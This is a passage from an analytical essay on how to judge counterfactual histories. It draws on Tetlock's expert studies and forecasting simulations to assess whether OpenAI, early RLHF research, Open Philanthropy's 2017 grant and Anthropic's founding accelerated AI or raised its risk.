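For GPT-4, with m at 34, this gives a delay of 18 to 32 months. For a capability that arrives ten years after GPT-3, it gives 4 to 54 months. The uncertainty about the pace is the same in both cases, but the second range is more than three times as wide. At the faster pace, the delay is gone after twelve years. If something other than the overhang kept progress faster after that, capabilities would arrive earlier than in real history.

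The claim that OpenAI brought AGI forward is harder to assess than a claim about ChatGPT or GPT-4, whose release dates are known. The date of AGI has to be forecast in both the actual and the imagined history, and forecasts are generally less accurate for more distant dates. Some of the uncertainty cancels, because an obstacle that delays AGI equally in both histories does not change the gap between the two dates. Uncertainty about how rivals, investors and governments would have responded does not cancel, because it exists only in the imagined history.

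Levy finds it ironic that some scholars who use counterfactuals argue that history is full of accidents, then change one and describe what follows as if no more could happen. The claim "Without OpenAI, AGI would be years further off" often has this form. The speaker thinks one decision in 2015 was enough to redirect the whole field, but assumes that no comparable decision would have redirected it again in the following decade or two.

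A claim about when a product from 2022 to 2024 would have been released avoids most of these problems. "If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, probably no company would have released a chatbot as capable as ChatGPT by the end of 2022" covers less than three years and concerns a few laboratories whose work is partly documented. The matching claim about AGI should be much weaker, because the evidence supports about as much as "AGI would probably have come somewhat later, though perhaps by only a few months." Even "later" is correct only if the late starters would not have overtaken the pioneers.

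## How reliably people judge counterfactual histories

Records can show that Google had enough chips to train a GPT-3 in 2019, but someone still has to judge how likely its managers were to use them for that. Nearly every counterfactual history depends on such judgments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who proposed the six criteria with Aaron Belkin, studied how well experts on world politics make these judgments. He found that experts with a strong theory dismissed alternatives that conflicted with it, while experts who imagined alternatives in detail came to find too many of them likely.

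### How experts protect a theory

People who think rivalry between the great powers made the First World War inevitable have a reason to resist the claim that a missed shot in Sarajevo would have prevented it. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about their general theories, and then about near misses, histories in which a small change leads to a very different outcome.

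The experts tended to reject near misses that undermined their own theories. This tendency was stronger among those who scored high on a measure that combined a preference for simple explanations with need for closure, the wish for a definite answer.

Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence has three ways to reject the claim that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war. They can say the antecedent was impossible because Kennedy would never have ordered an attack on the missile sites. They can grant the attack but deny the link to nuclear war, saying that Khrushchev would not have responded with nuclear weapons. Or they can grant some fighting but say that both leaders would soon have drawn back and history would have returned to its course.

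Tetlock's second study found that experts did the opposite when a near miss helped them defend a failed forecast. Some experts had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would keep power for at least another five years. After the party fell, they were especially likely to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded, and would have if the plotters had been more resolute. Again, the pattern was stronger among experts who liked closure and simplicity.

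Rejecting a near miss can be rational. A physicist who hears that a perpetual motion machine almost worked should trust the theory over the story, and an expert with good evidence for deterrence can reasonably do something similar. The two studies together are more worrying than the first alone, because if experts with the same style of thinking accept that history could easily have gone differently when a near miss would excuse them, but deny it when one would embarrass them, they probably aren't basing their view of history on the evidence.

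### "It would have happened anyway"

All three defences are common in arguments about AI, and both sides use them. The table gives typical versions. One side defends the view that AGI was coming at about the same time regardless, and the other defends the view that founding OpenAI set off a race.

| Defence | Protecting "AGI was coming anyway" | Protecting "OpenAI set off the race" |
|---|---|---|
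| The antecedent was impossible | So many people feared Google that somebody was bound to found OpenAI | Google's managers would never have paid for a GPT-3 |
| The link fails | Without GPT-3, the price of chips would still have set the pace | If Google had trained such a model first, it would have kept it secret and nobody would have followed |
| History would have returned to its course | Another laboratory would have built the same thing within a year or so | If the board had kept Altman out in 2023, the staff would have carried on racing at Microsoft |

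Any of these claims could be true. It is legitimate to look for ways history would have returned to its course, and "another laboratory would have built it" has real support in the case of GPT-3. But when the speaker has no particular laboratory in mind, "it would have happened anyway" only restates the speaker's theory and gives no evidence for it.

One way to tell the difference is to ask who would have done it, roughly when, and with whose money. Another is to ask whether the speaker would accept the same kind of answer from an opponent. For example, someone who accepts that "somebody" would have built GPT-3 should not require an opponent to name the Google manager who would have refused to build it.

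People who make forecasts about AI can also claim "I was almost right." Someone who said in 2019 that language models would soon stop improving could now say that they would have, if OpenAI had not spent so recklessly on them. That is a counterfactual about OpenAI's importance, but the speaker has a personal reason to believe it whatever OpenAI's role was, because it excuses the failed prediction.

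### When imagination inflates the odds

Imagining how things could have gone differently is the obvious remedy for a closed mind, and Tetlock and Lebow tried it in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general law that explains an event by showing that it was to be expected under the circumstances. The paper's correlational studies again linked belief in such laws to the rejection of near misses. In its experiments, Tetlock and Lebow encouraged experts to think about alternatives.

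In the experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending had been at each point in October 1962. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, since the crisis had to end one way or the other. Tetlock and Lebow then had experts unpack the violent endings into narrower possibilities, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread further, and judge each one separately. These separate probabilities added up to more than the experts gave to "a more violent ending" as a whole.

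Another experiment covered the rise of the West over most of the past thousand years. The alternatives to Western domination were that another civilisation came to dominate or that none did. Unpacking these alternatives had the same effect. Experts who had considered them one by one judged them so likely that their probabilities for the alternatives and the actual outcome added up to well over 100%.

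Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already reported this pattern in much simpler judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Naming a possibility reminds people of reasons to believe in it, and they don't lower their estimates of the other possibilities enough to compensate.

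In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reports that experts who drew on many different ideas generally forecast better than those with one big theory, but were also more likely to give scenarios too much credence. The people least likely to dismiss an alternative history unfairly may therefore also be the most likely to accept too many.

An invented example shows how this could distort an argument about AI. Suppose OpenAI had never been able to train GPT-3, and a careful person thinks there is a 70% chance that another laboratory would have published an equivalent before 2023 and a 30% chance that none would. A defender of OpenAI asks this person how likely each candidate is to have published first. The person answers Google (35%), DeepMind (30%), Microsoft or NVIDIA (20%), a Chinese company (15%) and anyone else (10%), which adds up to 110% instead of 70%. A critic asks instead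 why nobody might have published. The person answers that managers might have refused to pay (20%), the engineers might have failed (10%), the company might have kept the model secret (15%), or investors might have lost interest in AI (10%), which adds up to 55% instead of 30%.

| What the person has considered in detail | Somebody publishes | Nobody publishes | Total | "Nobody" after rescaling to 100% |
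|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Rivals that might succeed | 110% | 30% | 140% | 21% |
| Reasons they might all fail | 70% | 55% | 125% | 44% |
| Both | 110% | 55% | 165% | 33% |

The estimated chance that nobody publishes has moved between 21% and 44% without any new evidence. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% makes them look sound, but the side described in more detail still has an advantage. Describing both sides in equal detail works better here, but only because both sets of answers are inflated by similar amounts.

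Extra detail makes an outcome feel more probable to the reader, even though it makes the particular history less probable. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is persuasive largely because of its detail, which also makes it unlikely.

### Worlds that can be rerun

These experiments can show that judgments are inconsistent, but not which of them are wrong, because nobody knows the true chance that the missile crisis would have led to war. Intelligence analysts rely on counterfactuals whenever they decide what would have prevented a past failure, so IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced a research programme to find out whether people could get them right. The announcement, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that there had been little research on the accuracy of such judgments, and therefore little evidence that the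 lessons usually drawn from them were the right ones.

The programme used simulations, which researchers can rerun with one thing changed. According to IARPA, hundreds of people took part. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives the most detailed account of the first round. It describes four teams competing on four simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer playing all sides, and an invented epidemic called PurplePox.

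In one question, the forecasters received a report on a game in which the Inca had become by far the strongest power by turn 500. They had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the average outcome because they had run both versions many times. The forecasters had to weigh both obvious and indirect effects. For example, a weaker Inca empire might have done better because its neighbours would have attacked a more threatening rival instead.

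A team of superforecasters, whom Tetlock and colleagues had picked for their record of predicting world events, came first. Its accuracy was 0.6 standard deviations above that of the control group, students training to be intelligence analysts. The contractor Raytheon BBN's team came second, at 0.37 above the control group, and a third team did about as well as the students. If the standard deviations measure the spread between individual forecasters, and that spread is roughly normal, a typical superforecaster would have beaten about 73% of the students, and a typical member of Raytheon's team about 64%.

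The second figure may be more useful. The organisers had chosen the superforecasters for their ability, so their win could be due to that ability or to their methods. Raytheon recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, and screened them with intelligence and personality tests. Ability therefore still mattered, but none of them needed a record of good forecasts. The participants followed eight steps that alternated between working alone and talking to the group, which keeps people from agreeing too early.

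Subject knowledge did not guarantee accurate predictions. In PurplePox, the hardest of the four simulations, the superforecasters saw data from one county and had to predict how closing schools early would have affected a whole island. They consulted epidemiologists and found them useful, but when the researchers asked the epidemiologists for their own predictions, these were "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Ezra Karger, an economist on the winning team, said the simulation was hard because exponential growth is difficult to predict. Spending on AI models has also grown exponentially.

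These scores are preliminary, because Quartz reported them in 2020, after one round and before the researchers had published any papers. The game also differs greatly from the history of AI. Before answering, the team could run 50 games of its own with six civilisations in each, which gave Karger 300 cases for estimating how often each outcome occurred. Someone judging a world without OpenAI has one history and perhaps a dozen rival projects to work from.

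### What the language models got right

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts what happens up to 210 turns later, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

Because the game can be saved, Lee and colleagues could also copy it, change one thing and let both versions continue. They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They then compared how accurately the same model forecast the changed world with and without information about the change. The difference is the intervention gain.

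They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The average gain was positive for all nine main models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models therefore adjusted in the right direction on average, but not by much.

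A control test makes this result look less encouraging. Any "if" in a question might make a model change its answers, so Lee and colleagues gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing. Its score (lower is better) barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was a change of government, the score rose to 0.360, so the model was clearly responding to the change and not just to the wording. But answering 50% every time would have scored considerably better, so the model responded to the change without predicting its effects well. The positive gains can still be correct if the changed worlds were harder to forecast and the model would have done even worse without being told about the change.

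Ordinary forecasts became less accurate with distance, which is consistent with Fearon's argument about distance. Averaged over the nine models, the Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, though the worst score, 0.287, came at 150 turns. At 210 turns, the models would have done slightly better by answering 50% to every question. When they forecast amounts, such as the number of cities, the error at 210 turns was 4.8 times the error at 30.

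The models were also too sure that trends would continue. Lee and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same game, where wars, conquests and changes of government occasionally interrupt the trends. The models had to name an amount that they thought a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the most distant turns, about half of the treasuries fell below it. Many arguments about a world without OpenAI also extrapolate a trend, such as the trend in the size of other companies' models. People who do this should probably give wider ranges than feel natural.

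Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of interventions are demonstrations, too small to measure the skill precisely. Only ten people took the human version, and as a group they did no better than if they had given every answer equal probability. The nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The most important limit for AI history is that Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules. They don't change strategy because a rival is about to overtake them, whereas Microsoft changed its strategy when it feared Google.

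### Four schools of thought on China

No simulation exists for real history, so another approach is to check what people's own beliefs imply. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) tries this on American policy towards China. Many experts think relations went wrong because of particular American mistakes, but they disagree about which.

Scoblic and colleagues interviewed 15 experts, read many others, and sorted their views into four schools according to how aggressive they thought China's intentions were and how strong its capabilities. They turned each school's views into probabilities. For example, they estimated that the most worried school was 80% confident that China was aggressive. They also estimated the chance each school would give to each of five future events, such as a Chinese military attack within ten years, which made 20 forecasts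 in total.

They then considered four alternative pasts, in which the United States pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, took a firmer line in a dispute over the Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each change, they estimated how the schools' views of China today would differ and recalculated the forecasts, which gave 80 new ones.

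The changes to history hardly affected the forecasts. Members of the most worried school most strongly supported a better-defended Taiwan, yet they lowered their forecast of a Chinese attack only from 39% to 32% for a history in which Taiwan had spent more on its defence. Removing the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq lowered the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan by just three percentage points. None of the changes made a likely event unlikely. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that some famous turning points may be "red herring hinges", events that experts argue about even though they had little effect on what followed.

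The arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the worried school gives an attack a 45% chance if China is aggressive and 15% if it is not (both numbers are invented). At 80% confidence that China is aggressive, the forecast is

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39%.

If a different past lowered people's confidence in that belief about the present by ten points, to 70%, their forecast would fall by three points, to 36%. Similarly, someone might become much less sure that Google would have hesitated over GPT-3 but barely change their date for AGI.

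Scoblic and colleagues call their standard silver because the gold standard would be knowing what would really have happened, which is impossible. They measure how much a different past would change analysts' beliefs about the present, and those beliefs may be wrong. They also estimated the numbers from interviews and writings instead of asking the experts for them. They acknowledge that they may have misread phrases like "take seriously the possibility", and that other turning points, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization, might have mattered more.

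Tetlock's own earlier work raises a further problem. If experts protect their theories by dismissing near misses, a faithful model of their beliefs will also show that near misses change little. The method can't show whether the forecasts moved so little because the events did not matter or because each school had already decided that they couldn't. It is better at catching inconsistency. A hawk who says that a weak policy on Taiwan was a disaster, but whose forecast would be only seven points lower without it, has to give up one of these claims or explain how they fit together.

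The same exercise would be easy to do for AI. Critics and defenders of OpenAI could each estimate the probability of AGI by 2035, then estimate it again for a history in which Microsoft declined to invest in OpenAI in 2019. Some people who call OpenAI's founding a catastrophe might find that their forecast changes by only a few percentage points.

### A procedure for estimating a counterfactual

These findings suggest a way to guard against both errors when estimating a counterfactual. One example is whether another laboratory would have published a model as capable as GPT-3 before 2023 if Microsoft had refused to invest in OpenAI and nobody else had paid for GPT-3.

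1. Write down both histories, the one in which another laboratory publishes such a model and the one in which none does. Give them about the same length, and name the people or companies whose decisions matter in each.
2. Look at comparable cases before thinking about the details. For this question they include how quickly other companies' models were growing before GPT-3 and how far apart independent discoveries usually are.
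3. Estimate each history from its own direction. Ask how likely it is that some laboratory would have published. Then ask how likely it is that none would have, preferably on another day or of a different person, so that the second answer is not just 100% minus the first.
4. Add the two answers. If they are 75% and 45%, the total is 120%, and the chance that another laboratory would have published is 75% by the first answer and 55% by the second. Use 55% to 75% as the range until there is a reason to prefer one end.
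5. Ask a critic to rewrite the history that you find less likely. Someone who believes in it will usually make a better case for it than you did. Split both histories into the same number of paths, so that neither gains from extra detail.
6. Make a new estimate alone before discussing it with the critic, and another one afterwards.

The last step matters because people can overestimate how much discussion improves their judgment. Quartz describes a study in which Mellers and colleagues had people estimate quantities such as the populations of countries, first alone and then after talking in a group. Nearly everyone thought the discussion had helped, but only about half became more accurate. Groups improved when their most confident members were also the best informed, but did worse when those members knew least, because the others followed them.

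Someone without a critic can use what Gill and colleagues call "dialectical bootstrapping". They make an estimate, assume it is wrong, work out why it might be, and then make a second estimate from different assumptions or data. This is a weaker check than a critic provides, since people are seldom as hard on their own theory as an opponent would be.

It also helps if a defender and a critic of a counterfactual agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Gill and colleagues recommend that scholars with rival interpretations predict what still-closed archives contain, state their confidence in each prediction, and settle beforehand which predictions would count for which side. For example, a defender who thinks Google was about to build its own GPT-3 should expect its internal documents from 2019 and early 2020 to contain requests for the necessary computers, while a critic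 should expect no such requests, or requests that were refused. Both can write down their probabilities now and compare them with any documents released in a later lawsuit.

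## What a backfire verdict needs beyond a plausible alternative history

Ferguson has suggested that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. If so, Britain's entry into the war backfired badly. Lebow replies that this outcome would have required much more than a German victory over France. Germany would also have had to beat Russia, run the Continent in a way that benefited other nations, win over their peoples, start no more wars and become roughly as liberal as it is today. Ferguson offers no argument connecting the victory to these later steps.

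People who call the founding of OpenAI a mistake often stop after giving a plausible alternative history. Suppose they show that without the company, models as capable as GPT-3 would have arrived a year later. They would still need to show that the earlier arrival raised the risk. Lebow points out that people who write counterfactuals choose an outcome because of a larger effect they expect it to have, and that later events can cancel that effect even if the outcome happens. For these critics, the outcome is a later GPT-3 and the expected effect is a lower chance of catastrophe.

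### From an earlier date to a higher risk

To show that OpenAI increased the risk from AI by speeding up its development, critics first have to choose a baseline and keep to it. If they measure OpenAI's effect on speed against a world in which nobody scales up language models for years, they have to measure its effect on safety against that same world.

A backfire verdict also needs a link between timing and risk, such as an assumption that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. That number is invented, and people disagree even about whether delay lowers or raises the risk, because a late start could leave less time to prepare between the first capable language models and AGI.

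Some critics care more about the race than the date. They argue that it is harder to get two leading laboratories to slow down than one, though they grant that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway. Other people think that several competing AI systems would give humans more leverage than a single dominant one. They could accept everything the critics claim about the race and still deny that it raised the risk.

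A backfire verdict must also count the intervention's other effects, including its effects on what other people do. A participant in the 2020 discussion of OpenAI imagined a case in which DeepMind fails to build safe AI, OpenAI succeeds, and OpenAI exists only because of DeepMind. In that case, founding DeepMind reduced the risk, even if all of DeepMind's own work increased it.

Finally, the critics have to compare their alternative history with its rivals. Levy agrees with Harvey that all counterfactual analysis is comparative, and borrows a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos that compares a theory with both the evidence and the leading alternative theories. Goodman thought a counterfactual fails when it conflicts with a better-supported one, not merely because no law supports it. By this standard, critics of OpenAI gain little by saying that nobody can prove Google would have built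 a GPT-3, since nobody can prove the opposite either.

Harvey's work on Iraq illustrates what a proper comparison involves. To judge whether Gore would have gone to war, Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his probable advisers, public opinion, American intelligence failures and the likely dealings with Saddam Hussein. Levy remarks that many people had debated George W. Bush's personal role in the war, but few had considered that Gore's beliefs might help settle the question. An equivalent study of OpenAI would examine how careful Google and DeepMind would have been, in as much detail as critics have studied OpenAI.

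### Weighing several histories at once

Several alternative histories usually remain plausible after such a comparison, and a verdict has to take all of them into account. Let R be the risk of catastrophe in actual history, Rᵢ the risk in alternative history i, and wᵢ the probability that this history would have followed if the intervention had not happened. The weights add up to 100%. The intervention changed the risk by

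Σ wᵢ (R − Rᵢ).

Since each Rᵢ is a probability, their weighted average is the overall chance of catastrophe without the intervention. The sum is therefore the overall chance with the intervention minus the overall chance without it. If the sum is positive, the intervention backfired.

Here is an example in which every number is invented. It concerns a laboratory that its founders set up to make AI safer.

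| What happens without the laboratory | Weight | Actual risk minus risk in this history (percentage points) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick replacement: a similar laboratory does the same work a few months later | 50% | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Useful delay: AI comes years later and safety researchers use the time well | 30% | +3 | +0.90 |
| Careless catch-up: AI starts late, then hurried companies build it with little thought for safety | 20% | −4 | −0.80 |
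| Total | 100% | | +0.35 |

On these numbers, the laboratory raised the risk by about a third of a percentage point. But if we move a tenth of the total weight from the useful delay to the careless catch-up, the sum becomes 0.25 + 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.35, which means the laboratory lowered the risk. Moving half that much weight brings the sum to zero.

Nobody can estimate such weights to within five percentage points. In the earlier invented example about who would have published a GPT-3, the person's estimate moved by more than twenty points depending on which side they had considered in detail. The "quiet timeline" essay, which tells a version of the careless catch-up, could easily move a reader's weights by ten points.

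With the original weights, there was an 80% chance that the laboratory had made things worse. After the change, the chance is still 70%, but the overall effect is now a reduction in risk, because the one history that is more dangerous than ours is much more dangerous. So showing that an intervention probably made things worse doesn't show that it increased the risk overall.

Historians usually imagine a small change and ask whether the outcome would have been different. Schroeder, according to Levy, instead asks how much would have had to change to produce a different outcome. The same question helps test a backfire verdict. If the weights have to move by forty points before the sum changes sign, the verdict is fairly secure, but if five points are enough, it depends on guesswork.

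### Outcomes and blame

Some historians argue that timely public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow objects that fourteenth-century authorities would first have had to know that people could affect the spread of disease. Even if the historians are right about the measures, it would be unfair to blame the authorities for not taking them.

A backfire verdict describes what happened, so it doesn't settle whether the decision-makers are to blame. That depends on what they could reasonably have known and done. Levy says scholars judging a leader's responsibility have to identify the available choices and their likely consequences under the circumstances. Politicians use this distinction to defend themselves. Four years after voting to authorise force in Iraq, Hillary Clinton said the vote would have been different with what was known later.

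The weighted sum can also be used to assess blame, provided the weights are ones a careful person could have assigned at the time. If a careful founder would have calculated −0.35, and later evidence moves the sum to +0.35, founding the laboratory backfired but was a reasonable decision.

Such weights are hard to reconstruct accurately, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Written objections from the time are better evidence. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* warned of an arms race more than a year before the first GPT model, so OpenAI's leaders cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. However, the warning does not show that they should have agreed with it.

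Levy also recommends imagining the same events with the identities changed, to expose double standards. One critic of OpenAI passes this test, saying it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind as a rival.

### RLHF research

RLHF began partly as safety research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, wanted to show that training AI on expensive human judgments was practical, so that researchers would move on to the approach's harder problems. Critics say RLHF also made AI products more useful and profitable, which sped up the AI race. Christiano responds to them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

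In a footnote added long after the rest of the text, Christiano offers a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days.

The main critic in the replies to Christiano thinks ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credits RLHF with at least half of its impact. The critic estimates that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano estimates one to four weeks. The last column of the table uses the invented rate of one percentage point of risk per year.

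| Who estimates | What is missing from history | Delay to AGI | Risk avoided by the delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work at OpenAI | A few days | About 0.01 |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| The critic | RLHF's half of ChatGPT's impact | 4 to 8 weeks | 0.08 to 0.15 |

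Both sides are talking about weeks, whereas the commenter who blamed OpenAI for scaling and RLHF together was talking about years. The critic later raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after reports that it had 100 million users within two months, but that would still make the delay only 12 to 24 weeks. Both estimates predate the reasoning models of 2024, and could be too low if OpenAI's experience with RLHF helped it develop those models.

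Much of the disagreement is about what developers would have used instead of RLHF. Christiano thinks that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. The critic pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained it by imitation, as one outside observer guessed, then RLHF made a large difference. Another participant replied that Microsoft may have trained the chatbot poorly, since it had faults, such as constant repetition, that older models trained without RLHF lacked.

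They also disagree about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano argues that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic answers that Schulman cared about safety too and would have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI. The counterfactual then has to assume that Schulman changes course as well as Christiano.

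The critic asked for examples of RLHF teams that did not owe their existence to Christiano's. One apparent example, the team behind DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, is poor evidence of what would have happened without the early work, because DeepMind had developed RLHF jointly with OpenAI and had hired Irving, who started OpenAI's team for applying it to language models.

Another commenter in the same discussion argued that the early work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and was harmful if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something sooner can matter a great deal and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

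The commenter has a point, because if others would soon have done the same work, doing it early brought less benefit as well as less harm. Christiano replies that the early work came before RLHF mattered commercially, so safety researchers gained time while companies gained little. His reply is consistent, but it depends on the researchers having used that time well.

Several proposed safety methods build on RLHF, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. But Christiano concedes that these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than expected before they worked in interesting ways, so researchers could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. Christiano also accepts that most of the benefits disappear if the approach cannot work for powerful AI.

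The evidence supports the claim that early work on RLHF brought useful chatbots forward somewhat, but it does not settle whether the work raised the risk. Even by the critic's figures, the harm from lost time is around a tenth of a percentage point. A modest contribution to safety could outweigh that harm, but nobody has measured how much the work contributed.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

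Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. A counterfactual without the grant requires an unusually simple change to history, because one foundation could have declined to make it.

Some critics of the grant say the money sped OpenAI up. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, considers the possibility that the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, in which case OpenAI must have wanted something else, which Hoffman takes to be public approval from a foundation that cared about safety. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* adds that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups working directly on how to give a superintelligence the right values. The first two complaints conflict,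 because a trivial sum cannot have accelerated OpenAI much, so a critic has to choose between them or find a middle position.

The grant was a larger share of OpenAI's funding than it looked, because donors gave only a small part of what they had pledged. OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, and the grant could have covered almost a third of that amount each year for three years.

One critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts investors. A $30 million grant pays for thirty draws, which give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If other donors had already paid for a hundred draws, the grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. If other donors would have replaced the grant, it would have added nothing.

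The fullest defence comes from someone who reread messages from 2016 and spoke to Karnofsky. They think that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or other donors would have given more. They even hope that the grant slowed things down. OpenAI was over a year old when it received the grant, so the grant did not create it. Since the two sides disagree about whether the money sped OpenAI up or slowed it down, even the narrow verdict on speed is undetermined.

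The effect of the board seat is even harder to assess. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year and later voted to dismiss Altman. If the grant led to Toner's appointment, its effects include that dismissal, which some people also consider good and others bad. The defender says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but legal restrictions, the defender adds, may limit what anyone can disclose. Open Philanthropy had planned a detailed review after three years, but people who later looked for a published version did not find one.

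Lebow says that the choice of counterfactual can decide an assessment, as it can with this grant. If OpenAI would have found the same money elsewhere, the foundation gained some influence and did little harm. If OpenAI would have gone without, the foundation gained that influence but also sped up AI. Hoffman compares the grant with other uses of the money, and counts it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Even a harmless grant could therefore have been a poor choice if the foundation would otherwise have spent the $30 million on better safety work.

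### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic, with the declared aim of making AI safe. They argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful leading company can influence how the others behave. Critics answer that the founders added another strong competitor to a race they considered dangerous. Neither side has a widely cited estimate in weeks or months like those for RLHF.

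"Anthropic is never founded" covers several histories. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept some of its best researchers and perhaps more people willing to object to its decisions. They could also have gone to DeepMind, or set up a small institute that studied other companies' models. Keeping them at OpenAI changes history the most, since it requires removing their reasons for leaving. Supposing that early investors turned them down would be simpler.

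Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company had a working chatbot in spring 2022 and did not release it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so this restraint delayed the chatbot boom by about eight months at most, and only if Anthropic's chatbot would have caused a similar sensation.

Safety policies provide another test. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. If they were following Anthropic's example, founding Anthropic had a benefit that founding an institute without leading models might not have had. But the dates do not show how soon the others would have acted without that example, and METR had been promoting the same idea, so another company might have gone first. It is also unclear how much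 these policies have reduced the risk.

The critics' argument that Anthropic speeds up AI progress is stronger now than it was in 2021. By late 2026 Anthropic believed that it trained models more efficiently than its rivals, which suggests that it adds to the pace of progress. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much, because Anthropic keeps much of the evidence private. That secrecy limits how much Anthropic speeds up other companies, but it doesn't slow Anthropic itself.

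The evidence supports the narrow claim that there is one more leading AI developer than there would have been if the founders had stayed at OpenAI or joined DeepMind. Whether that raised the risk depends on how much the company influences its rivals and how much it hurries them, and there are no good estimates of either.

### Grading the four verdicts

A backfire verdict is supported if its antecedent and baseline are clear and every reasonable set of weights gives a positive sum. It is supported only for a narrow outcome if the evidence shows an effect on something like the date of a product, but not on risk. Otherwise it is undetermined. The table grades the four cases on these criteria by judgment, treating higher risk from AGI as the outcome.

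| Criterion | RLHF research | 2017 grant | Founding of Anthropic | No OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Minimal rewrite | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Cotenability | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Theoretical and statistical consistency | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Projectability | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Historical accuracy | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
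| Temporal proximity | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Comparison of rivals | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| **Verdict** | Narrow outcome only: useful chatbots came somewhat sooner | Undetermined, even for speed | Narrow outcome only: one more leading developer | Narrow outcome only: large language models came sooner |

A clean antecedent is not enough to support a backfire verdict. The OpenAI grant has the smallest antecedent of the four cases, but its verdict is the least certain because so little is known about what OpenAI would have done without the money or what the board seat achieved. The verdict on RLHF is the best supported, mainly because both sides gave numbers and argued about the same alternatives.

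The verdicts also overlap, so a critic cannot add them up. A history without OpenAI would also lack the grant, Anthropic and much of the early work on RLHF.

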